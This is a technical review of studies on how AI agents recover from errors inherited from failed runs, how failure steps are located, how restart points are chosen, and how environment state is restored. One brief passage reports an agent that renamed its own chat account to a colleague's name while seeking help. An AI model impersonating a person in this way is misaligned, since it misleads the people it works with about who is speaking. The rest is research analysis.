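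Agents can recover without awareness as Bu and colleagues measure it, although they call awareness a prerequisite for recovery. GUI-Owl-7B recognised the error in only 5.9% of cases, yet it completed at least 8.1% of tasks at every depth. It may sometimes have noticed the error later, or not needed to notice it at all. For example, if the previous agent clicked a button and nothing happened, the new agent can click it again without realising that it is correcting an error.

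Hu and colleagues found that, averaged over six agents, the pass rate was 15.6% in runs where the agent recognised the inherited error and 12.2% in runs where it did not. Even this small difference may overstate the benefit of noticing, since an error that is easy to see may also be easy to fix. Many agents that noticed a problem left the affected data unchanged or repaired only some of the consequences. Similarly, Dokme and colleagues found that telling a model there was an error, or even where it was, made almost no difference on scripted tasks.

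In a further experiment on GUI-RobustEval, Bu and colleagues added a second model to review the failed run, with notes from other attempts at the same task. Awareness rose from 60.4% to 67.1% with the reviewer. Success rose from 42.9% without the reviewer to 44.3% when the acting model did not receive the reviewer's advice, and to 46.1% when it did. Better diagnosis helped, but more than half of the attempts still failed.

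### Which errors agents recover from

Success depends strongly on the type of error. The rates below are averages over five agents and all four depths. A run with several labels counts in several rows.

| Error type | What went wrong | Runs with this label | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing error | The agent enters the wrong text, often in the wrong place | 21 | 45.4 |
| Incorrect interface element | It chooses the wrong button or menu item | 64 | 43.1 |
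| Ineffective action | Its action changes nothing | 68 | 42.6 |
| Grounding failure | It chooses the right target but misses it | 105 | 35.2 |
| Missed step | It skips a necessary action, such as saving | 67 | 28.6 |
| Incorrect tool use | It uses an unsuitable command, shortcut or function | 50 | 23.1 |
| Lack of knowledge | It chooses a poor strategy because it doesn't know the application | 31 | 22.9 |
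| Incorrect parameter | It enters or selects a wrong value | 36 | 22.8 |
| Misunderstood objective | It pursues a different goal | 23 | 16.7 |
| Wrong target | It edits the wrong file, column or slide | 40 | 12.7 |
| Failure to stop | It continues after the task is complete or clearly impossible | 13 | 11.1 |

The mistakes with the highest recovery rates tend to show up in the next screenshot and take one or two actions to fix. A wrong-target error is harder to see because the edit works. If an agent sorts column C instead of column D, the screenshot still shows a sorted column. To recover, the agent has to reread the request, undo the change to C and sort D.

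The difference between 45.4% and 12.7% is unlikely to be due to chance alone, even though the figures come from only 21 and 40 runs. The order of neighbouring rows is much less certain, especially near the bottom, where one type has only 13 runs. RoTS-32B beats the five-agent average on every type, by 6 to 11 points, and the order of the types hardly changes.

The table does not reliably rank the errors by how hard they are to repair, though. If one agent misunderstands an instruction, the instruction may be ambiguous, and a second agent could misunderstand it in the same way from a clean start. The low success rate would then be due to the task rather than the state that the first agent left behind. Bu and colleagues do not report fresh-run success by error type or break down the results for each type by depth. If depth 0 is error-free, each rate in the table also includes cases in which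 the error had not yet happened.

### What repairs and conversions change

The corrected steps give the new agent a head start. An expert has checked the earlier work and corrected it where necessary, so the agent only has to fix one error and complete the rest of the task. At depth 1, where the error is present under either definition, four of the six agents with a fresh-run score in the table above did better than on fresh runs, even though one might expect the error and possibly harder tasks to lower their scores. Qwen3-VL-Plus completed 46.1% of tasks after an error and 35.2% from a clean start.

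The fresh OSWorld score is therefore a poor control for GUI-RobustEval. A better control would start the same agent from the corrected steps just before the error, so that both sets of runs include the head start. Depth 0 may be this control, but its definition is too unclear to tell.

The corrections also make the cases less natural. Suppose the agent in the `sar` case had first misread the package check and reinstalled the software, which broke a setting. An expert would correct this earlier mistake, so the new agent would face only the misplaced file, while in a real deployment it would also face the broken setting. GUI-RobustEval is therefore likely to overestimate how often agents rescue runs that contain several mistakes. On the other hand, an agent may be less inclined to question a history that is correct except for its last few steps than one full of visible mistakes.

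This drawback is worth accepting because, if several unrelated errors remained, nobody could tell which one the agent had failed to fix, and the distance from "the" error would be unclear. Recovery-Bench leaves all the errors in, so its failures can't be attributed to particular mistakes. Repairing the other errors makes attribution possible, but the test then depends on the experts' judgement. When either of two mistakes would have ruined the run, they have to choose which one to keep.

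Correcting a mistake can also disrupt the steps that follow it. The agent originally made its later clicks on a machine that still contained the mistake, so if the correction moves a window, a replayed click may land on the wrong thing. The human check should catch such cases, but runs with complicated earlier mistakes may then be less likely to enter the test set. Hu and colleagues repair their runs in a similar way and discard a run when the repair fails.

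Converting between formats also changes the history. Bu and colleagues' common form records what the agent did but has no obvious place for its reasons. In the `sar` case, the summary would contain the command but perhaps not the agent's belief that the terminal was already in the Desktop folder. Losing that false belief could keep the new agent from being misled, but it could also remove the clearest evidence of what went wrong. Another model's mistake may also look like the new agent's own once it is converted to the new agent's format.

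The history also needs more conversion for some agents than for others. OpenCUA and RoTS-32B already write their actions as PyAutoGUI code, but other agents work from a history translated into a different format. An awkward translation may make an agent do badly for reasons unrelated to the error. Bu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, but argue that the measured decline in each agent's performance with depth is still valid because they convert its history the same way at every depth. That is reasonable, though comparisons between agents are less reliable.

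Three of the tested agents, OpenCUA-7B, OpenCUA-32B and GUI-Owl-7B, also supplied some of the failed runs. They therefore face a mix of their own and other agents' failures, while Qwen3-VL-Plus, which was not among the 12 source agents, faces only other agents' failures. Bu and colleagues do not report results separately for the two kinds of failure. This is unlikely to explain large differences between agents, because each agent faces mostly other agents' mistakes.

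### How many failed runs remain

The 1,216 cases come from far fewer than 1,216 runs, because one run can supply a case at each of the four depths. There must be at least 1,216 / 4 = 304 original runs. The table of error types provides an upper limit. Bu and colleagues labelled each original run, and the labels add up to 518. Since every run has at least one label, there can be at most 518 runs:

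$$304 \le \text{original runs} \le 518$$

If every run supplied all four depths, there would be exactly 304 runs with an average of 1.7 labels each. That average fits the statement that one mistake often has several causes. The scores at different depths would also come from the same failures, so a change in the mix of cases could not explain a decline with depth.

Either way, only 20% to 35% of the roughly 1,500 collected failures entered the test set. Bu and colleagues do not explain what happened to the rest. Some runs probably ended too soon after the error. The printed `sar` run, for example, stops one step after the faulty command, so it could supply a case at depth 5 only if the full run was longer. But early endings are unlikely to account for most of the loss. In the data from Hu and colleagues, 443 of 602 failures (74%) supplied a state at depth 5, even though they also excluded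 errors that had already become obvious. Other failures were probably dropped because the replay did not reproduce the original state, or because the experts could not cleanly repair earlier mistakes.

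## Finding the error in a failed run and choosing where to restart: ReTRACE and related studies

GUI-RobustEval depends on experts to mark the step where each run went wrong, because a failed run does not include this information. The verifier checks only the final state, and the record shows only what happened, not what would have happened if the agent had acted differently at a given step. The end of the run often does not help locate the error either. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* that the last step was labelled correct in 84.1% of failed coding and command-line runs.

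### Three steps that can each look like "the error"

Suppose again that the old web service is still running when the agent overwrites the configuration file, and that its memory holds the only remaining copy of the database address. The run could then go as follows:

- **Step 12, the first wrong action:** The agent overwrites the file. It could still undo the damage by reading the address from the running service.
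- **Step 14, the point of no return:** The agent stops the old service in order to restart it with the new settings. This destroys the last copy of the address.
- **Step 15, the first visible symptom:** The new service crashes with a database error.

If the experimenter restarts the run just before the crash, at the end of step 14, no agent can complete the task. At the end of step 13 a repair is possible but difficult, and at the end of step 11 there is nothing to repair.

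The symptom can also come before the point of no return, as it would have if a backup of the file had existed and the agent had deleted it at step 30 while tidying up. Some runs may have no point of no return until time runs out. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. It could have written to the right person at almost any time.

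An agent's first wrong action often comes long before the failure becomes visible. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, annotated 1,794 command-line coding runs and found that failures typically began within the first few steps and often stayed hidden until the agent could no longer recover.

### What annotators look for

Rahman and colleagues count a step as an error if the agent made a decision that changed the state, rather than just looking at something, if that decision was wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time, and if it took the task away from any path that could still solve it. They call the earliest such step the "first mistake".

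Overwriting the configuration file at step 12 would normally qualify. But if the service's documentation had wrongly said that new settings are merged with old ones, the step would not meet the second condition, even though it caused the failure.

Rahman and colleagues allow for a later step to offset the error, so the third condition does not mark a point of no return. Agents still completed the task in 30.5% of runs that contained a first mistake. The share was 72% on SWE-bench, where agents fix bugs in real software, and 19% on Terminal-Bench. About 43% of all failed runs had no single turning point, because the failure built up gradually. It is not obvious how to use these runs in a recovery test that needs one error step per run.

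In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) annotated 170 failed runs from 11 kinds of task. They define the critical failure as the first "unrecoverable" one, but their annotators marked the earliest failure from which the agent did not recover. These can be different steps. The agent in the example never repaired the configuration file, so the annotators' rule gives step 12, although recovery only became impossible at step 14. Annotators cannot establish from a transcript alone that recovery was impossible.

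### How far annotators agree

Studies usually report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two annotators agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, two annotators reached 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on which step contained the first one. A third annotator tried to settle disagreements, and the researchers dropped the few runs that remained unresolved.

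Barke and colleagues report a kappa of 0.89 for 30 runs. They present it as evidence that annotators used the failure categories consistently, so it may measure agreement on the type of failure more than on the step. Annotation took 20 to 24 minutes per run, about ten times as long as GUI-RobustEval's budget allowed if one expert did all the work there.

Wang and colleagues had Claude annotate 95 failed runs, marking the earliest step that led to each failure. For 88 of these, they could compare Claude's step with a human label from Who&When, a public collection of failed runs by teams of agents. The two were at most one step apart in 66% of the short runs (median 9 steps) and 45% of the long runs (median 33 steps). These figures do not measure agreement between people, and the human annotators used a different definition, marking the step whose correction would have prevented the failure.

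Chance explains part of the difference between short and long runs. If two annotators each picked one of $n$ steps at random, they would land at most one step apart with probability

$$\frac{3n-2}{n^2}$$

The agreement expected by chance is 31% for runs of 9 steps and 9% for runs of 33 steps. Correcting the observed agreement for chance, as kappa does, gives about 0.51 for the short runs and 0.40 for the long ones. Long runs are still harder, but the gap is smaller than in the raw percentages.

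Claude chose an earlier step than the human annotators in 37 runs and a later one in 11. When it chose an earlier step, a plan or a list of facts usually already contained the wrong assumption, and the agent merely acted on it at the human-labelled step. Restarting such a run just before the human-labelled step would leave the wrong assumption in the agent's history.

Wang and colleagues estimate that restoring the agent's own state to just before the failure began would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 others, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so Wang and colleagues expect a restored agent to fail the same way. They judged this from the transcripts and did not restart any runs. Sampling again from the restored state might produce a better plan, but it would not correct a faulty task description.

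### How well models find the error

Barke and colleagues built a tool, also called AgentRx, to locate the critical failure automatically. It derives rules from the descriptions of the agent's tools, any written policy and the run itself, then checks each step against those rules. For example, if an agent reports that 11 T-shirt options are available, AgentRx can recount them in the shop's data. A language model, GPT-5 in the main experiments, then reads the run and the list of violations and identifies the critical step.

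| Type of run | Runs | Median steps | Exact step found by GPT-5 alone (%) | With AgentRx (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail customer service | 39 | 36 | 29.9 | 42.7 |
| Web and file tasks | 44 | 33 | 32.6 | 36.4 |
| Mixed tasks from earlier collections | 45 | 10 | 51.9 | 61.5 |
| Cloud-service incidents | 42 | 3 | 80.2 | 82.5 |

Barke and colleagues report an average improvement of 75%, but this is a relative gain over an earlier method, which found the step in only 18.8% of the retail runs. Compared with GPT-5 alone, AgentRx gains between 2 and 13 percentage points. Even these figures slightly overstate the gain, because the last column shows the best of several versions for each type of run. For the cloud-service incidents, the best version did not use the list of violations.

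AgentRx can also mistake a symptom for the cause. In one run, an agent based its plan on the false assumption that it had downloaded a PDF. Rather than this error, AgentRx picked out a content filter that blocked the run much later, at step 51.

Rahman and colleagues tested how well six models could find the first mistake in a failed run. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest on SWE-bench, at 26.8%, and GPT-5.5 scored highest on Terminal-Bench, at 32.3%. Counting answers within three steps of the mistake as correct raised the best scores to 48.7% and 54.2%. A model with only 4 billion parameters, which Rahman and colleagues trained on their annotations, located mistakes more accurately than the much larger models.

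Restarting three steps too late is much worse than restarting three steps too early. In the web service example, an agent restarted from step 9 repeats a few sound steps, while one restarted from step 15 is on a machine where the address no longer exists.

### Testing a suspected step by replay

Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that labelling a finished transcript cannot separate the cause of a failure from events that merely accompanied it. An experimenter can test whether a step caused the failure by restoring the state before it, changing the step and letting the agent continue. This counterfactual test produces the alternative course of events that the transcript lacks.

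*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) does this for every step in turn. It keeps the earlier actions fixed, has the same agent choose its next action again, and continues the run to the end several times. But choosing again at step 3 also changes everything that follows. The agent may avoid overwriting the file at step 12 only because it gets another chance at that step, which makes the harmless step 3 look like a cause.

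Shah therefore looks for the "point of commitment", the latest step at which a new choice still has a statistically clear effect on the outcome. This is the last chance to rescue the run, not the first wrong action. In the web service example, the point of commitment would be step 14 if the agent sometimes inspects the old service there instead of stopping it. If the agent rarely does so, the method could miss the effect in a small sample and place the point of commitment too early.

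Some runs fail only because two separate steps both go wrong, so correcting either one rescues the run. For these cases, Shah estimates how much each step contributed. On an artificial example with two equally responsible steps, the estimates were 0.44 and 0.45. All validation so far uses artificial examples with known causes, so it does not show how well the method works on real agents.

*CausalFlow* (2026) tests corrected steps by re-executing programming and arithmetic tasks. For browsing tasks, it uses a language model to predict whether the corrected run would have succeeded, which is again a judgement based on a transcript.

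*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested 13 models on 62 failed runs in a simulated back office for an online shop. Each model read a failed run and proposed one replacement action at one step. The harness restored the state before that step, executed the replacement and let the original agent continue five times. As a control, it did the same with the agent's original action. The best model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 points over the control, but no difference between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

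In one of these runs, the agent had to pay a customer compensation for late deliveries and confirm it by email. The verifier failed the run because the email was missing or incomplete. The control runs show how the chance of success changed along the way:

| Last original action replayed | Successful continuations |
|---|---|
| Step 34 | 0 of 5 |
| Step 42, the last refund | 3 of 5 |
| Step 43, the faulty email | 1 of 5 |

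Nine of the models proposed a better email at step 43. When the harness sent it, all five continuations succeeded for seven of these models, and four of five succeeded for each of the other two. The best restart point was therefore probably after the last refund, because restarting there keeps the correct work and drops only the email. Five continuations per step are too few to be sure of the differences in the table, but the differences are consistent with the problem the verifier reported.

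A model that usually agrees with others about the faulty step is not necessarily good at repairing it. In 87% of runs, GPT-6 Astra picked the step that the other models chose most often. That was the highest rate of any model, but Astra came eighth in repairs. A model's choice can also change when the question is repeated. When Canale and Soulis asked GPT-6 Luna the same question twice, it named the same step only 74% of the time.

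A successful repair at one step shows that intervening there works, but the run may have first gone wrong at another step. In the web service example, the mistake was at step 12, yet a model might rescue the run by replacing step 14 with a command that reads the address from the old service's memory.

### ReTRACE: restarting failed runs from four places

Bang and colleagues measured how much the choice of restart point matters. Most of their test framework, ReTRACE, uses errors that a model introduces on purpose, but this experiment uses natural failures. EvoCUA-32B, an open computer-use model, attempted OSWorld tasks with a limit of 50 steps. Bang and colleagues kept the runs that failed and excluded those they could not replay, which may have changed the mix of failures. This left 83 runs. The same model then continued its own failed runs from four places:

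- **The beginning:** a complete reset, equivalent to a fresh run.
- **A random earlier step:** chosen once per failed run and used for all attempts.
- **The step before the error:** one step before the error step $E$, which another model, Qwen3.6-Plus, had identified.
- **A step chosen by a model:** Qwen3.6-Plus read the run up to the error and chose where to return.

For every restart point except the beginning, the harness restored the state by replaying the recorded actions. EvoCUA-32B then made five independent attempts from each restart point. If a replay diverged from the recording, for instance because a window opened too slowly, the harness retried it up to three times.

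Success@K is the share of failed runs for which at least one of $K$ attempts completes the task. If one attempt at run $i$ succeeds with probability $p_i$, the expected score over $n$ runs is

$$\text{Success@}K = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^K\right]$$

Success@1 is the average success rate of a single attempt. With a higher $K$, the score measures whether the agent can complete the task in at least one of $K$ attempts, assuming something other than the agent identifies the successful one.

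Bang and colleagues plot Success@K from $K=1$ to $K=5$ for each restart point. Restarting from any of the three points inside the failed run worked better than a complete reset, but the advantage shrank as $K$ grew.

Even a random restart point helped, probably because the steps before the error were often sound. The agent may already have opened the right program and found the right file, so it would not have to get those steps right again. However, the point was chosen at random only from the part of the run before the error that Qwen3.6-Plus detected, so it still depended on that model.

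Exactly what $E$ marks is unclear. Bang and colleagues describe it as the step where the agent first goes off track. They instruct Qwen3.6-Plus to find the step "where the error becomes visible", but also to flag an earlier step if later screens reveal a mistake there. In the web service example, $E$ could therefore be the overwritten file or the crash. If it were the crash, going back one step would undo only the restart of the service. The separate instructions for choosing a restart point are clearer because they specify the earliest point where the agent left the best path. Bang and colleagues do not compare either choice with human labels for these runs.

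### Why the advantage shrinks with more attempts

Bang and colleagues explain that repeated full restarts also give the agent more chances to succeed, but these extra chances do not necessarily narrow the gap. In both of the invented cases below, a single attempt succeeds 40% of the time from a later step and 20% of the time from the beginning.

| $K$ | Mixed tasks: later step (%) | Mixed tasks: beginning (%) | Gap | Equal tasks: later step (%) | Equal tasks: beginning (%) | Gap |
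|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 40.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 2 | 48.0 | 32.0 | 16.0 | 64.0 | 36.0 | 28.0 |
| 3 | 49.6 | 39.2 | 10.4 | 78.4 | 48.8 | 29.6 |
| 5 | 50.0 | 46.1 | 3.9 | 92.2 | 67.2 | 25.0 |

With equal tasks, the agent has a 40% chance of completing each task from the later step and a 20% chance from the beginning, and the gap grows at first as the agent makes more attempts. With mixed tasks, the agent can't do half of them, and it completes the other half 80% of the time from the later step and 40% of the time from the beginning. The gap then shrinks immediately, because a few full restarts are enough to complete most of the tasks the agent can do.

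For a single task with chances $p$ from the later step and $q$ from the beginning, the gap at $K=2$ is

$$(p-q)(2-p-q)$$

This is smaller than the gap at $K=1$, which is $p-q$, only if $p$ and $q$ add up to more than 1. The curves in ReTRACE therefore suggest that the restart point mattered mainly on tasks that EvoCUA-32B could often complete anyway. Some of the original failures were probably bad luck, since one failed attempt was enough for a run to be included. On such tasks, a good restart point reduces the number of attempts needed but does little to extend what the agent can do.

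Harmful mistakes that Qwen3.6-Plus missed could also shrink the gap. All five attempts from a later step replay the same actions, so if those actions include such a mistake, it affects every attempt. Each full restart can follow a different plan and may avoid the mistake.

The experiment covers only one agent and 83 runs. A score near 50% has a standard error of about 5.5 points, so small differences between the three later restart points could be due to chance. Bang and colleagues do not specify whether replayed steps count towards the 50-step limit. If replayed steps don't count, the later restart points give the agent extra steps.

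The harness also restored every state for the agent. In a separate experiment on OSWorld, agents had to undo their own mistakes through the screen during a task. EvoCUA-32B's success rate fell from 54.9% to 51.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 70.3% to 71.8%. With only two runs per setting, both changes could be noise. So far, the benefit is clear only when the harness restores the state.

### Continuing from the error or rolling it back

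The experiment on failed runs has no condition in which the agent continues from the error, so it cannot show whether going back was necessary. In *Not Every Divergence Should Be Suppressed*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare continuing with going back. From an error state $s$, they sample $k$ runs that continue with the error in place and $k$ runs that first roll it back. The success rate is $p_{\text{cont}}$ for the first set and $p_{\text{roll}}$ for the second.

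Both sets of runs get the budget that remained at the error state. If the web service run has a limit of 60 steps and the takeover comes after step 15, each new run gets 45 steps, including those that restart from the end of step 11. Otherwise, rolling back could look better just because those runs had more steps left.

Jiang and colleagues then assign one of three labels:

| Label | Condition |
|---|---|
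| Recoverable | $p_{\text{cont}} \ge 0.50$ |
| Irreversible but avoidable | $p_{\text{cont}} \le 0.25$ and $p_{\text{roll}} \ge 0.50$ |
| Ambiguous | Everything else |

The condition on $p_{\text{roll}}$ helps to distinguish a damaged state from a task that is too hard. If the agent fails both ways, the task may be too hard, so the state counts as ambiguous.

However, the labels do not always identify the better option. A state with $p_{\text{cont}}=0.5$ and $p_{\text{roll}}=1$ counts as recoverable, although rolling back would double the success rate. The label "irreversible" also overstates the evidence, because an agent can fail to make a repair that is possible.

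Jiang and colleagues applied the test to 200 error states from AIME, a school mathematics competition. A 9-billion-parameter model made the errors, and a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family continued the work. The researchers labelled 65 states recoverable, 34 irreversible but avoidable, and 101 ambiguous. The larger model inherited errors in mathematics problems and had no machine to repair, so the proportions may be very different for computer-use agents.

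A small $k$ can easily produce the wrong label. Suppose 2 of 4 continuations from the broken web service succeed, and 3 of 4 succeed after a rollback. Then $p_{\text{cont}}=0.50$ and the state is labeled recoverable. If one of the two successful continuations had failed, $p_{\text{cont}}$ would be 0.25 and the state would be labeled irreversible but avoidable. With $k=4$, no result can fall between these two thresholds.

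To see how often this happens, suppose the true success rates are 20% when continuing and 80% after a rollback, so the correct label is "irreversible but avoidable". The chance of each label is as follows.

| $k$ on each side | Recoverable (%) | Irreversible but avoidable (%) | Ambiguous (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 64.0 | 16.0 |
| 2 | 36.0 | 61.4 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 18.1 | 79.7 | 2.2 |
| 8 | 5.6 | 78.9 | 15.5 |
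| 16 | 0.7 | 79.7 | 19.6 |

Two continuations produce more false "recoverable" labels than one, because one success in two already gives a rate of 0.50. With 16 continuations, the state is almost never labelled recoverable, but it is still labelled ambiguous about a fifth of the time because its true rate of 20% is close to the 25% threshold.

The AIME results look as if $k$ was very small or repeated continuations hardly varied. In the 34 irreversible states, the average of $p_{\text{cont}}-p_{\text{roll}}$ was −1.000, so every continuation failed and every rollback succeeded. In the 65 recoverable states, the average was 0.185, which matches 12/65, the result if every continuation succeeded and the rollback failed in 12 states. Jiang and colleagues take the opposite signs as evidence that the two groups need opposite treatment. But with one continuation and one rollback per state, the labels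 alone would produce opposite signs even if continuing and rolling back were equally good in every state.

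## Rebuilding the failure state: a branching experiment on SWE-bench

To compare a continuation with a rollback, the experimenter must be able to restore the environment to an earlier state. If the rebuilt machine lacks a file or a running program that the original had, the new runs start from a failure that no agent produced. The experimenter can load a snapshot or replay the recorded actions, but each method misses different parts of the state.

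### What each method captures

Some snapshots contain only files, while others also contain the memory of running programs. A files-only snapshot would lose the database address that the old web service still holds in memory. Action replay can restore the address because the harness starts the service with the original configuration file before overwriting it.

| Part of the state | Snapshot of files | Snapshot of files and processes | Action replay |
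|---|---|---|---|
| Files | Restored | Restored | Rebuilt, if the commands have the same effects again |
| Running processes | Missing | Restored, but their network connections may have closed | Started again, so their memory may differ |
| Date and time | Not restored | Usually not restored | Not restored, and the commands run at a new time |
| Remote services and accounts | Stay as they are now | Stay as they are now | Receive the same requests again |

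A delay before restoring the run causes problems for both methods. If the agent received a login token valid for an hour and the experimenter loads the snapshot the next day, the token will have expired. Action replay requests a new token, but a recorded command that installs the latest version of a package may now install a different version.

Restoring only the files or only the running process creates a state that never existed. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes both cases. If only the files are restored, the live process still holds contents in memory that are no longer on the disk. If only the process is restored, it works with files that have since changed.

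*TenonAgent* (2026) lists conditions under which restoring the files is enough. Each action must run as a new process, and that process and any others it starts must finish. Later actions must not depend on a background server, an open connection or a live shell, and everything they need must be in designated folders. The web service task breaks these conditions because the service runs in the background. Fixing a bug in a code library usually meets them, since the agent mostly edits files and runs tests that finish.

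### What restoring costs

To start $K$ continuations after step $k$ by action replay, the harness has to execute about

$$K \times k$$

recorded actions, and more if some replays fail and need repeating. Ten continuations from step 40 need 400 actions. Restarting ten times before each of the 40 steps, as Shah's method would, needs $10 \times (0+1+\dots+39) = 7{,}800$. These actions don't call the model, so they cost machine time but no tokens. With snapshots, the harness has nothing to replay, but it has to save and store the states.

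Dong and colleagues measured these overheads during tree search on SWE-bench, where an agent keeps returning to earlier steps to try different actions. They compared replay with E2B and CubeSandbox, which save whole virtual machines, and with their own system, DeltaBox, which saves only what has changed since the last snapshot.

| Method | Saving a state (seconds) | Restoring a state (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
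| Action replay | 0.31, once per search | 14.2 |
| CubeSandbox | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| E2B | 1.07 | 0.42 |
| DeltaBox | 0.011 | 0.002 |

Executing the old actions took about half of the 14.2 seconds. Restarting the agent's process and reloading its indexes took most of the rest. The searches were at most 15 steps deep, so replaying 40 or 100 steps would take longer.

Restore speed matters less in a recovery test than in tree search. In the searches, the agent returned to earlier states so often that saving and restoring took up 41.5% of the running time with E2B and 46.3% with CubeSandbox. In a recovery test, each restored state leads to a whole new run, in which the model may work for many minutes.

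A bigger problem is that the experimenter doesn't know in advance which runs will fail or where. Suppose an agent makes 100 runs of 40 steps, 20 of them fail, and the experimenter wants ten continuations from each failure. With E2B's save and load times, saving a snapshot after every step and loading the ones needed would take about 73 minutes. If a replay takes 14.2 seconds, replaying each failure ten times would take 47 minutes. Replaying each failure once, saving the result and loading it ten times would take 6.5 minutes. This would remain the fastest option unless a single replay took several minutes.

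Another advantage of this combined method, which Li and colleagues used on Terminal-Bench, is that ten copies of one snapshot all start in the same state, whereas ten separate replays can produce slightly different machines.

Saving every step is more practical if the system stores only the changes. In the SWE-bench searches, an average step changed about 12% of the process memory and 0.005% of the file data. Even so, DeltaBox's memory use grew 4.7-fold within 28 checkpoints when it kept them all ready to run. About 77% of the checkpoints in a typical search followed actions that only read files, so DeltaBox can limit this growth by skipping those checkpoints and repeating the reads when needed.

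*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also saves only the changes, mostly while the harness waits for the model's next response. Taking a snapshot after every action added 1% to the running time on nine Terminal-Bench tasks and less than 3% on 16 software configuration tasks. Full snapshots added 20% and 59%.

### Forking ordinary runs in new containers

*The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) tested action replay on a larger scale. It studied model routers, programs that send each step of a task to the cheapest model that can handle it. Developers usually evaluate routers on recorded runs, and the paper examined whether this works for agents.

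The agents were two open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B, with 4 and 14 billion parameters. They worked on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked selection of bug-fixing tasks, with a limit of 50 steps. The procedure was as follows:

1. One model attempts the task from the start, and the harness records the run.
2. The harness chooses two fork points, at 30% and 70% of the run's length.
3. For each continuation, it starts a new container and executes the recorded actions before the fork again.
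4. It puts the recorded history into the context of the model that takes over.
5. Either the same model or the other one continues until the run ends.

A control fork continues the run with the same model. It shows how far the run drifts from the recording when the experimenter rebuilds the state but changes nothing else. Only a difference larger than this drift can be attributed to changing the model.

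Gonuguntla did not select runs for failure. Almost all the runs failed anyway, since the models solved at most 3% of the tasks on their own, but nobody marked where the runs went wrong. The study therefore provides no useful recovery rate. It is relevant here because it tests restoration.

The harness replayed 11,702 actions for 708 continuations, about 17 per continuation. After each action, it compared the return code with the recorded one. A return code is a number that a command reports when it ends, usually 0 for success. All but one of the codes matched (99.99%), so 707 of the 708 replays matched from beginning to end.

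At that rate, about 96% of replays would still match at every step after 500 actions. In a less reliable environment where 1% of actions behaved differently, only 61% would match after 50 actions.

A matching return code is also weak evidence that an action had the same effect. The text-editing command `sed` returns 0 even if it finds nothing to replace, so an edit can fail unnoticed on a file that differs from the original. Agents often pipe test output through a second command that shortens it, and the shell then normally reports that command's code, which is 0 whether the tests pass or fail. A command that starts a service in the background returns 0 even if the service then crashes.

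Li and colleagues ran the verifier, which confirms that the task still fails but not that it fails for the same reason. A stricter check would compare the printed output and the contents of the changed files.

The control forks provide better evidence than the return codes that the rebuilt machines behaved like the originals. When Qwen3-14B continued its own runs, about half of the continuations repeated every remaining command exactly. The model reads the output of each command before it writes the next one, so exact repetition would be unlikely if the rebuilt machines had behaved differently. In the other half, the experiment cannot show whether the machine or the model caused the difference.

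### Why a recording cannot replace a live continuation

It would take much less compute to evaluate a new model without running it, by assuming that the rest of the recorded run would have stayed the same. Gonuguntla measured how long this assumption holds, counting recorded actions as valid until the new run issued its first command that differed from the recording.

| Model in the original run | Fork point | Control forks that diverged (%) | Recorded actions still valid, same model (%) | Recorded actions still valid, other model (%) |
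|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 30% | 95.5 | 27.3 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 70% | 90.1 | 62.7 | 34.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% | 53.3 | 73.8 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 70% | 50.0 | 85.8 | 39.4 |

After an early change of model, only 3% to 8% of the recorded actions stayed valid. In about three quarters of these continuations, the new model's first command differed from the recording. The evidence is clearest in Qwen3-14B's runs, where 73.8% of the actions stayed valid when the same model continued, compared with 8.0% after the early change, so most of the drop is due to changing the model.

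These figures overstate how quickly the state of the machines diverges. Gonuguntla compared the exact text of the commands, so an agent that prints a file with `head` instead of `cat` counts as having diverged, although neither command changes the file. Such differences may be common, since many actions in the searches by Dong and colleagues only read files. They still matter for the rest of the run because they change the text in the model's context.

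Gonuguntla also tried to predict the result of each change of model from the recordings. Gonuguntla predicted success if the new model had solved the task in its own run from the start. The predictions agreed with the live results in 97% to 100% of cases, but mainly because nearly every run failed. They missed all three successes that followed a change of model, and the two successes they predicted did not happen.

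Five cases are too few to estimate how often such predictions are wrong. But they are likely to fail in recovery tests, because results from fresh runs predicted recovery poorly in the experiment by Li and colleagues.

### Why temperature 0 does not make runs repeatable

Runs varied even at temperature 0, where the server chooses the most probable token every time. Gonuguntla used this setting in every run, and Qwen3-4B diverged from its own recorded run in 90% to 96% of control forks, while Qwen3-14B diverged in about half.

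The two models used different compressed number formats, FP8 and AWQ. Gonuguntla concludes that repeatability depends on how the server runs the model. But the formats alone may not explain the gap, because the models also differ in size and produce different runs.

The variation comes from rounding. A computer rounds its results as it adds numbers, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, for example,

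$$(1.00 + 0.004) + 0.004 = 1.00, \qquad 1.00 + (0.004 + 0.004) = 1.01$$

*The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains why the order varies from run to run. Servers usually process several users' requests together, and the number of requests can change how the server adds numbers. This changes the scores only slightly, but according to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), it can change the chosen token when the two best candidates score almost the same.

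A single token can then change the rest of the run. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) describes two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 on the same SWE-bench task. Their reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, then diverged and led to different approaches. Only one run solved the task.

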